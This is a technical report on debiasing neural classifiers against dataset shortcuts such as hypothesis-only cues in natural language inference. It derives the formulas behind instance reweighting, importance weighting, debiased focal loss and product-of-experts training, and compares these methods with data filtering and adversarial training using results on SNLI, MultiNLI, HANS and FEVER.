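# Instance reweighting for debiasing neural classifiers, compared with data filtering and adversarial training

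## Dataset shortcuts and the three ways of training against them

A neural classifier is a network that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as a topic to a news article or a diagnosis to an X-ray. It learns from examples that people have labelled. Often those examples contain a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is unreliable for the task. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, or a dataset bias, and a network trained on the data will usually depend on it. Debiasing means training a classifier to depend less on the shortcut. Instance reweighting does this by giving less weight during training to examples that can be classified correctly using the shortcut alone. The main alternatives are data filtering, which removes examples from the training data, and adversarial training, which trains the classifier against a second network that learns to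 detect the shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

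### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

Ordinary training makes the classifier's average error on the training examples as small as possible. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, express this as choosing the classifier $f$ that minimizes

$$R(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the training inputs, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are their labels, and the loss $\ell$ measures how bad each prediction is. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The whole procedure is called empirical risk minimization.

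Any feature that makes the correct label more predictable lowers the sum in this formula, whether the feature belongs to the task or just happens to go along with the label. Ordinary testing doesn't expose the problem, because the test examples usually come from the same source and contain the same shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset of stars and moons, in which the stars are always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons are in the other two corners. A classifier could use shape, the number of white pixels or position, and all three rules do well on new images made the same way. The standard network they trained used position, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when they placed the shapes elsewhere.

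Using a shortcut is often optimal under the training objective. If the genuine feature and the shortcut each only partly predict the label, the most accurate classifier has to use both. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) takes this point from earlier models of the problem, then shows that networks can rely on the shortcut even when the genuine feature predicts the label perfectly. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) similarly proves that, in regression, the setting that minimizes test error leaves the model partly dependent on the spurious feature. So a debiased classifier will probably lose some in-distribution accuracy (accuracy on test data drawn the same way as the training data), and a small loss doesn't by itself mean the method has failed.

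### The running example: natural language inference

Much of the research on debiasing text classifiers uses natural language inference. In this task, the classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it might be either.

The shortcuts in this task come from how researchers collected the data. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015) showed photo captions to about 2,500 online workers. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the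 examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

Workers who have to write many such sentences fall into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that entailed hypotheses tend to contain generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors", while neutral ones tend to add a purpose or a cause. Contradictions tend to contain "nobody", "no" or "never". Two other signs of contradiction are "sleeping", since a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes, and "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

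These cues can be extremely reliable. In the SNLI training data, 99.7% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020, *HypoNLI*). A classifier that gives each of the three labels a probability of one third has a loss of about 1.10 per example. A classifier that uses only the word "Nobody" can reduce its average loss on these examples to about 0.02. Comparing the hypothesis with the premise could reduce the loss by at most another 0.02, so these examples do little to train the network to make that comparison.

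A second shortcut involves both sentences. If every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label is usually entailment. "The judge was paid by the actor" does entail "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" doesn't, although it contains the same words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that draws on more kinds of text, has 2,158 training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. Even the 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a network could handle those by learning a separate shortcut about negation.

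An example is aligned if the shortcut gives the right label, as in the 2,158, and conflicting if it gives the wrong one, as in the 261. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the aligned examples are correctly labeled. The problem is that they far outnumber the conflicting ones, and reweighting changes that proportion.

### How much of a dataset a shortcut can solve

A simple way to measure a shortcut is to hide part of the input. If the premise matters, a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always picks the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. Gururangan and colleagues tried this with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text, and got 67.0% on SNLI and between 52% and 54% on MultiNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0%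 on SNLI with a neural network. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always picking the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tested.

Fact verification has the same weakness. In the FEVER dataset, the classifier reads a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the claims alone. Its accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the most common label, and only about 8 points below that of a leading system that read the evidence. The annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation, and 83% of the claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes".

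Some of what a partial-input model exploits is real knowledge. In an example from Poliak and colleagues, a reader can doubt that a campaign was sentient without seeing the premise. Schuster and colleagues checked for this in FEVER by replacing a claim-only model's pretrained word vectors with random ones, which removes most knowledge of the world. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so most of the signal in FEVER does seem to come from the wording. A high partial-input score also doesn't prove that a classifier with the full input uses the shortcut, only that the shortcut is available. To test whether full models rely on it, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the examples their hypothesis-only model got right and the ones it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first part and 72.7% on the second. This is strong evidence of reliance, though some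 of the examples in the second part may simply be harder.

Replacing human writers with language models doesn't remove the shortcuts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. BERT classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting data, compared with 72% on the human-written version. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

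### The test sets

SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs, all built on photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which has about 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Its "matched" test set covers the five genres in the training set, and its "mismatched" test set covers the other five. Workers wrote the hypotheses in much the same way as for SNLI, so both test sets contain the usual shortcuts. This report therefore treats accuracy on both as in-distribution, although the mismatched set differs from the training set in genre.

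The other sets are challenge sets, in which a known shortcut gives wrong or random answers:

- **HANS**, by McCoy and colleagues, contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and in half of the pairs the premise doesn't entail it. On that half, four models trained on MultiNLI mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%.
- **The hard subsets** of SNLI and MultiNLI are the test examples that the fastText model of Gururangan and colleagues got wrong. Liu and colleagues built a second, smaller version from examples whose give-away phrases all point to the wrong label.
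- **FEVER Symmetric**, by Schuster and colleagues, has 956 claim-evidence pairs. For each original pair they wrote a second one stating a contrary fact, and then crossed the two, so that every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. A model that reads only the claim can do no better than chance.
- **VQA-CP** covers questions about images. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged existing data so that the typical answer to each type of question changes between training and testing. For "what sport" questions the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The best existing model they tried fell from 59.7% on the second version of the original data to 36.3%.

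These sets are still in use. *DBR* (2025), which proposes a newer debiasing method, reports results on HANS, FEVER Symmetric and a hard subset of MultiNLI. They are also narrow. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested BERT on SNLI pairs with different amounts of shared wording. When the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, BERT recognised only 13.3% of the non-entailed pairs, compared with 83.0% when between 80% and 100% of the words were shared. At very low overlap, BERT made the opposite error and missed almost half of the true entailments. HANS tests only full overlap, so a model can improve on it and still treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment.

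### Three families of methods

**Reweighting** keeps all the data and changes how much each example counts. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses one version as a baseline. A bias-only model first learns to predict the label from the shortcut alone. The main model, the classifier that will be used, then trains on the same examples, each weighted by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gave to the correct label. Product of experts, a closely related method, also starts with a bias-only model but combines the two models' predictions during training instead of weighting the examples.

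**Removing examples** changes the dataset but not the training procedure. Down-sampling deletes enough examples to weaken the link between the shortcut and the label. Liu and colleagues, for instance, removed hypotheses that contained give-away phrases. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deletion can backfire. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which makes it a new shortcut.

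**Adversarial training** acts on the network's internal representation, the list of numbers into which its encoder turns a text. In one method from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), a second classifier learns to predict the label from the representation of the hypothesis alone. Training reverses the signal that passes from this classifier back to the encoder, which pushes the encoder to make that prediction harder. Training the main classifier also pushes the encoder to keep information that helps with the full task.

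Grunenwald and colleagues study one of the other approaches, a method that looks for relationships that hold equally well across several training environments. It requires data in which the strength of the shortcut varies.

### Two words with several meanings

"Adversarial" has several meanings in this literature. In computer security and much of computer vision, adversarial training means training on inputs with tiny changes chosen to fool the network. In this report, it means only training an encoder against a second network. Adversarial filtering removes the examples that simple models predict most reliably, so it is a form of data filtering. Papers don't always distinguish these meanings. For example, the related-work section of *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies the word both to filtering and to adding new training data.

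"Bias" here can mean either a dataset shortcut or unfairness between demographic groups, such as when a classifier makes more mistakes about women than about men. The two can coincide. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool that Amazon developed from past human decisions, which favoured men. Removing applicants' names didn't help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

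The same methods apply to both problems because a demographic attribute can be a shortcut, just as the word "nobody" is in SNLI. Suppose most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women. Gender then helps to predict the profession, male nurses are the conflicting examples, and a classifier that relies on gender will misclassify them more often. A developer can give those examples more weight, remove some of the female nurses, or train an encoder that hides gender. Researchers also share test data across the two problems. For example, *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) discusses COMPAS, a standard dataset in fairness research, alongside image collections with spurious correlations.

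Clark and colleagues note, however, that fairness researchers often want to erase an attribute such as gender, whereas the features behind a dataset shortcut are usually essential to the task. A classifier can't judge a hypothesis without reading its words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues against balancing away spurious correlations in general but makes an exception for social biases, because there is a reason to keep a model from learning those correlations at all. Gaps in error rates don't always come from shortcuts, so removing a shortcut may not close the gap. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) also warns that tests of gender bias built on natural language inference may partly be measuring known artifacts of the inference data.

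## How the weights are computed and how they change what is learned

The basic procedure for instance reweighting is the one that Clark and colleagues used as a baseline for their own methods:

1. Train the bias-only model on the training set, showing it only the shortcut features. For the hypothesis-only shortcut in natural language inference, it sees the hypothesis but not the premise.
2. For each training example, record $b$, the probability that this model gives to the correct label.
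3. Give the example the weight $w = 1 - b$.
4. Train the main model on the full inputs, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.
5. Discard the bias-only model. At test time the main model makes its predictions alone.

Networks train on small batches of examples, updating after each one. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, keep the bias-only model fixed during step 4 and divide by the sum of the weights in the batch. For a batch of $m$ examples with losses $\ell_1$ to $\ell_m$, the loss is

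$$L = \frac{w_1 \ell_1 + w_2 \ell_2 + \dots + w_m \ell_m}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_m}$$

In a batch with three aligned examples at $b = 0.9$ and one conflicting example at $b = 0.1$, the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so the conflicting example supplies 75% of the total weight instead of 25%. Dividing by the sum keeps the updates at roughly their usual size, but it makes only differences within a batch matter. If all four examples had $b = 0.9$, the batch would have the same effect as in ordinary training. Some of the intended down-weighting is therefore lost when batches are small.

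### Choosing the bias-only model

Developers use their knowledge of the shortcut to build the bias-only model. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves that some such knowledge is necessary. Two problems can produce identical training data but need opposite predictors, because the feature that is reliable in one is the shortcut in the other. No algorithm can determine from the inputs and labels alone which problem it has been given. In the proof's examples, a predictor exists that is 90% accurate however the shortcut's relationship to the label changes, but an algorithm without knowledge of the shortcut does no better than guessing on some test data.

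Researchers usually supply this knowledge by choosing the bias-only model's input features. For the word-overlap shortcut, Clark and colleagues used features such as the percentage of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. Liu and colleagues also built a bias-only model that uses only the lengths of the two sentences. It classified 41.3% of MultiNLI examples correctly, about 6 points better than always choosing the most common label.

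A bias-only model that is too capable can lower the main model's accuracy. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) compared several bias-only models on SNLI, using a method close to the product of experts described below. With a hypothesis-only model that was 61.8% accurate, the in-distribution accuracy of one of the main models fell only from 88.0% to 86.3%. With a model that was 81.2% accurate and saw the words of both sentences but not their order, the same main model's accuracy fell to 62.3%. The words of the two sentences contain much of what the task requires, so the method discouraged the main model from learning the task itself.

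A large network can also memorize the labels of individual training examples, including those whose labels conflict with the shortcut. It then gives the correct labels of these conflicting examples a high probability, so their weights fall towards zero even though they should count most. Clark and colleagues warn about overfitting in a footnote, though they consider most bias-only models too simple for it to matter.

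The usual remedy is to take $b$ from held-out predictions. The developer splits the training set into, say, ten parts and trains ten bias-only models, each on nine of the parts. Each model predicts the labels of the part it hasn't seen. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, did this with ten BERT models that read only the hypotheses. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use a similar procedure, which they justify by saying that models can memorize their training data.

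Another option is to keep the bias-only model weak. In *DBR*, it is a one-layer network whose only input is an example's top shortcut words. It trains for one pass over 1,000 to 3,000 randomly chosen examples, so nearly all its predictions are for examples it was not trained on.

### What the weights do to the labels

The effect of the weights is easiest to work out if the bias-only model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Among the examples where a calibrated model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.8, 80% are contradictions.

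Consider all the training examples that share one value of the shortcut, such as the hypotheses that contain "nobody". Let $b_k$ be the probability that the bias-only model gives to label $k$ for these examples. A fraction $b_k$ of them have label $k$, and each of those has weight $1 - b_k$. The total weight on label $k$ is therefore proportional to $b_k(1 - b_k)$, and its share of the weight is

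$$\frac{b_k(1-b_k)}{\sum_j b_j(1-b_j)}$$

With two labels, $b_2 = 1 - b_1$, so the two products are equal. Each label gets half the weight no matter how strong the shortcut was, so the shortcut no longer helps to predict the label.

With three labels, reweighting only partly balances them. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the products are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, and the shares are about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The shortcut still predicts the same label, but more weakly. This holds in general, because the products for two labels differ by $(b_1 - b_2)(1 - b_1 - b_2)$, which is positive whenever $b_1$ is larger than $b_2$ and a third label has some probability. But no label can end up with more than half the weight. For the SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody", the share of contradictions falls from 99.7% to about 50%.

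The table compares this rule with two others that are explained below. It shows the share of the weight that each label receives.

| Weight | Two labels | Three labels | Three labels, one nearly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.03, 0.485, 0.485 |
| $1-b$ | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 |
| $(1-b)^2$ | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 |
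| $1/b$ | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

In the last column, the shortcut almost rules out one label but doesn't help choose between the other two. The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about one half on nearly every example, so weighting by $1 - b$ gives nearly all examples the same weight and changes very little. Clark and colleagues tested a planted shortcut of this kind.

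The $1 - b$ rule also changes how much each value of the shortcut counts overall. The average weight for a given value is $1 - \sum_k b_k^2$, which is 0.34 when the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.67 when the shortcut is uninformative. The main model therefore learns more from inputs where the shortcut is uninformative, as well as from examples that conflict with it.

These changes carry over to the main model's predictions. Let $P(k \mid x)$ be the true probability of label $k$ for input $x$ in the training distribution. Ordinary training fits the model to this probability. With weights $w_k$, the prediction that minimizes the average weighted cross-entropy is proportional to $w_k P(k \mid x)$.

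Suppose the shortcut in a sentence pair alone gives the three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the rest of the pair gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the labels are equally common and the two sources of evidence are independent given the label, the combined probabilities are 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. An ordinary classifier would follow the shortcut and choose the first label. Weights of $1 - b$ change the best prediction to 0.31, 0.52 and 0.17, so the classifier chooses the second label. Weights of $1/b$ give 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the same probabilities as the rest of the pair alone. A real network may not reach these ideal predictions.

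### Inverse weights and importance weighting

Weights of $1/b$ are a case of importance weighting, an older statistical technique for learning about one distribution from a sample of another. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the basic identity. If the data come from a distribution $p$ and the distribution of interest is $q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ell\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{q}{p}\,\ell\right]$$

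The average loss under $q$ equals the average loss under $p$ when each example's loss is multiplied by the example's probability under $q$ divided by its probability under $p$.

For debiasing, a natural choice of $q$ is a distribution that resembles the training data except that the shortcut and the label are independent. Write $y$ for the label, $z$ for the shortcut and $x$ for the whole input. The training distribution is $p(z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(x \mid y, z)$. The balanced distribution replaces $p(y \mid z)$ with $p(y)$, the overall frequency of the label. Everything else cancels, and the weight is

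$$w = \frac{q(x, y, z)}{p(x, y, z)} = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

Puli and colleagues (2021) derive this weight. A calibrated bias-only model estimates the denominator, so $b$ replaces it. If the labels are equally common, $p(y)$ is constant and the weight is proportional to $1/b$. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for natural language inference: training with weights of $1/P(y \mid h)$, where $h$ is the hypothesis, is equivalent to training on data in which the hypothesis artifacts are balanced across the labels.

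With two labels, weighting by $1 - b$ or $1/b$ balances the labels within each value of the shortcut. The two schemes differ only in how much each value counts overall, which $1/b$ leaves proportional to the value's frequency in the data. With three or more labels, only $1/b$ completely removes the association between the shortcut and the label.

The balanced distribution is a sensible target if the association between shortcut and label can change in any direction at deployment. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) still defines the goal as a predictor whose average loss doesn't depend on that association. If nothing else changes between training and testing, this predictor gives the probability of the label given only the content relevant to the label.

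Puli and colleagues stress in the 2021 paper that features mixing the shortcut with the label can still predict the label after balancing. Suppose that pneumonia and an old scanner both make an X-ray brighter. After balancing, the scanner no longer predicts pneumonia, but brightness still does, with the scanner's effect adding noise. In a hospital that uses the old scanner only for healthy patients, a bright image could instead indicate a healthy patient. The paper therefore adds a second step, which penalizes the main model's representation if it depends on the shortcut in the balanced data. A second network estimates the size of the penalty, so the full method combines reweighting with something close to adversarial training.

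Inverse weights can be large enough to cause practical problems. For a hypothesis containing "Nobody", the weight $p(y)/b$ is about 0.33 if the label is contradiction. If the remaining 0.3% of examples are split evenly between the other two labels, the weight for each is about 222. Estimating $b$ as 0.001 instead of 0.0015 would raise that weight to 333.

*Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) reweights pairs of questions from the website Quora. The task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and the shortcut is how often each question occurs in the dataset. With the average weight set to 1, the weights ranged from 0.51 to 4,953.17. Such weights make training erratic when they multiply the losses, so the researchers instead drew examples for each batch with probabilities proportional to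 the weights. The average update is the same, but an example with a large weight appears many times instead of causing one huge update.

For natural language inference, Zhang and colleagues smoothed the weights:

$$w = \frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\,P(y \mid h) + \varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, no weight can exceed 100. The paper measures how much of the shortcut remains by training a new hypothesis-only model on the weighted SNLI data and computing its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random example of a label above a random example without it (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.85 without weights, 0.48 with unsmoothed weights, 0.53 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 0.77 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. So the weights remove most of the shortcut, but the result depends heavily on the smoothing. The paper attributes the below-chance score to errors in the estimated probabilities.

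Kimura and Hino describe two general versions of the same compromise. One raises the ratio $q/p$ to a power between 0 and 1, and the other replaces its denominator with a mixture of $p$ and $q$, which amounts to the smoothing above. Both make training more stable but introduce some bias. The $1 - b$ rule needs no adjustment because its weights never exceed 1. Uneven weights of any kind also reduce the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average.

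### When the bias-only model is miscalibrated

If the bias-only model is overconfident, the weights reverse the correlation between the shortcut and the label. Suppose that 80% of the examples with some shortcut value have label 1 and 20% have label 2, but the bias-only model assigns them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. With weights of $1 - b$, label 1 gets a total weight of $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$ and label 2 gets $0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.19$. Label 2 now has 83% of the weight, so the main model can lower its weighted loss by predicting label 2 for that shortcut value. An underconfident model that assigns 0.65 and 0.35 leaves label 1 with 68% of the weight, so much of the correlation remains. With two labels, inverse weights produce the same shares.

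*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem for inverse weights and the product of experts. It proves, for two equally common labels, that once the calibration error passes a threshold, further error makes the main model agree less often with the genuine rule. It also shows that debiasing changes a prediction that was best for in-distribution data exactly when the bias-only model gives the predicted label a higher probability than the full input justifies. An overconfident bias-only model can therefore reduce accuracy on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests.

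The bias-only models that Xiong and colleagues took from earlier work were poorly calibrated. For a claim-only model on FEVER, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 7.11 percentage points. They reduced it to 1.73 with Dirichlet calibration, which fits a small additional model to correct the probabilities. On the first version of FEVER Symmetric, BERT scored 56.5% with ordinary training, 60.8% with inverse weights from the uncalibrated model and 63.8% with inverse weights from the calibrated one. Calibration also raised in-distribution accuracy from 84.3% to 87.0%, almost matching the 87.1% of ordinary training.

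The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On HANS, calibration raised the score for inverse weights from 68.4% to 69.4%, which is within the variation between training runs. For the hypothesis-only shortcut in MultiNLI, in-distribution accuracy fell slightly, from 83.1% to 82.5%, which fits the theory because this bias-only model had been underconfident. Improvements in image classification were inconsistent. But calibration takes little compute compared with training the main model, and the FEVER results suggest that it can matter about as much as reweighting itself.

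### Other formulas for the weights

*Nuisances via Negativa* treats several debiasing methods as variations on one scheme, in which a model that relies on the shortcut guides the training of a second model. These methods include importance weighting, product of experts and Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples that an ordinary network misclassified, so nobody has to specify the shortcut.

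**Debiased focal loss.** Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, add an exponent to the basic rule. If $p_y$ is the main model's probability for the correct label, the loss on an example is

$$-(1-b)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training and $\gamma = 1$ gives the $1 - b$ rule. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ throughout. If the bias-only model is calibrated, an exponent of 2 overcorrects when the shortcut favours one label (first two columns of the table above). With two labels, it reverses the shortcut exactly, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.2 and 0.8. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, an exponent of about 1.4 balances the labels. When the shortcut nearly rules out one label, an exponent of 2 is too small to balance the labels, and that label's share rises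 only from 0.03 to 0.10.

This calculation assumes a finished bias-only model, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train it alongside the main model. Early in training, the bias-only model's predictions are uncertain, so the weights are nearly equal. They become more unequal as it learns. The two models can share an encoder, but the bias-only model's loss doesn't update it, because that would train the encoder to represent the shortcut more clearly.

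**Balancing phrases directly.** Schuster and colleagues do without a bias-only model. They give each training example $i$ a weight of $1 + \alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is positive, and choose these numbers before training the main model. For each word or short phrase $j$ in the claims, let $s_{jc}$ be the weighted share of the examples containing it that have label $c$. They then minimize

$$\sum_j \max_c s_{jc} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

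The first term is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the labels, and the second, scaled by $\lambda$, discourages large weights. Reweighting FEVER reduced the share of claims containing "did not" that are labelled "refutes" from 0.83 to 0.35, close to the one third that perfect balance would give. For "yet to", the share fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Using $1 - b$ weights from a calibrated model that saw only whether "did not" was present would leave the "did not" share at 0.48 to 0.50. The phrase method balances much better but covers only the phrases in its list. A combination of phrases could still predict the label even if each phrase is individually balanced.

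**Counting groups.** If the dataset records the shortcut for every example and the shortcut has few values, the developer can compute $p(y)/p(y \mid z)$ by counting. Suppose 1,000 biographies describe 450 female nurses, 50 male nurses, 100 female surgeons and 400 male surgeons. Half the people are nurses, but 450 of the 550 women are, so a female nurse gets a weight of $0.5 / 0.818 = 0.61$. A male nurse gets 4.5, a female surgeon 2.75 and a male surgeon 0.56. After weighting, each profession counts as 275 women and 225 men, so gender no longer helps predict profession. A simpler version weights each example by one over the size of its group (here, a combination of profession and gender), which also makes the weighted numbers of women and men equal.

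Counting fails when the shortcut has many possible values. Puli and colleagues (2021) used the border of an image as the shortcut. Hardly any two borders are identical, so most groups would contain a single image. They had to train a model to estimate $p(y \mid z)$, as in the basic procedure.

When a dataset contains several shortcuts, Liu and colleagues multiply the weights from separate bias-only models, so an example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.8 from each of three models has a weight of $0.2^3 = 0.008$. This can overcorrect when the shortcuts overlap. If two models detect the same shortcut and both give the correct label probability $b$, the weight is $(1-b)^2$, which in the two-label case makes the shortcut predict the opposite label in the weighted data. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead average the bias-only predictions before applying the debiased focal loss.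 This avoids the overcorrection, but a weak bias-only model can dilute the predictions of a strong one.

### Product of experts

The product of experts doesn't assign weights. During training it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. If $p_k$ is the main model's probability for label $k$, the combined probability is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

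The loss is the cross-entropy of this combined prediction, and training updates only the main model if the bias-only model is already fixed. When the bias-only model already predicts the correct label, the main model reduces the loss only slightly by predicting it too. At test time, the main model again makes predictions alone.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* describes this as down-weighting examples dynamically according to the bias-only model's confidence. That is only part of what happens, as the gradients show. A gradient tells training how far and in which direction to change the network. For the main model's score for label $k$, before conversion to a probability, the gradients are:

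- **Ordinary training:** $p_k - t_k$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others
- **Reweighting:** $(1 - b)(p_k - t_k)$
- **Product of experts:** $\hat p_k - t_k$

Reweighting multiplies the ordinary gradient by the same number throughout training. In the product of experts, the gradient depends on both models' current predictions.

Suppose the bias-only model gives the three labels of an aligned example probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first label is correct. Reweighting always reduces the gradient to 20% of its ordinary size. With the product of experts, the reduction depends on the main model's prediction. The gradient on the correct label's score is 30% of its ordinary size if the main model gives every label one third. It is 14% if the main model gives the correct label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, because both models are right. It is 74% if the main model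 gives the second label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. The product of experts therefore still corrects serious mistakes on aligned examples, while reweighting corrects them only weakly.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, like He, Zha and Wang, note that if the bias-only model is certain of the correct label, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training. He, Zha and Wang found that their version converged slowly, and they trained BERT for eight passes over the data instead of four.

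Xiong and colleagues show that, despite these differences, the product of experts and inverse weights have the same ideal solution, in which the main model gives each label a probability proportional to $P(k \mid x)/b_k$. Weights of $1 - b$ have a different solution when there are more than two labels.

### The independence assumption and the learned-mixin

Dividing by $b_k$ is justified if the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that, under this assumption,

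$$p(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid \text{shortcut})\; p(y \mid \text{rest})}{p(y)}$$

The bias-only model supplies the first factor, so the main model has to supply the second. If the labels are equally common, $p(y)$ makes no difference.

The assumption often fails, because the rest of the input can show whether the shortcut is reliable. The word-overlap shortcut in MultiNLI is probably an example. About half of the training examples that contradict it have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, so a network with access to the premise can often predict when the shortcut will be wrong. The bias-only model receives only the overlap as input, so its confidence is the same with or without the negation.

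The main model then learns to cancel the bias-only model's errors. Suppose that on some recognizable inputs all three labels are equally likely, but the bias-only model assigns them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. For the normalized product of the two models to be uniform, the main model has to assign about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. Used alone at test time, it is biased against the shortcut's label. Reweighting has the same weakness because its weights depend on the same probabilities. With weights of $1 - b$, the best prediction on these inputs would be 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

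Clark and colleagues designed a variant called the learned-mixin to deal with this. It lets the main model decide, for each input, how far to trust the bias-only model:

$$\hat p_k \propto p_k\, b_k^{\,g(x)}$$

The network computes $g(x)$ from its last hidden layer, using a function that keeps it positive so that it can't reverse the shortcut's prediction. A value of 1 gives the ordinary product of experts, and a value near 0 removes nearly all of the bias-only model's influence. On the inputs in the example above, the network can set $g(x)$ near 0 and give each label a probability of one third.

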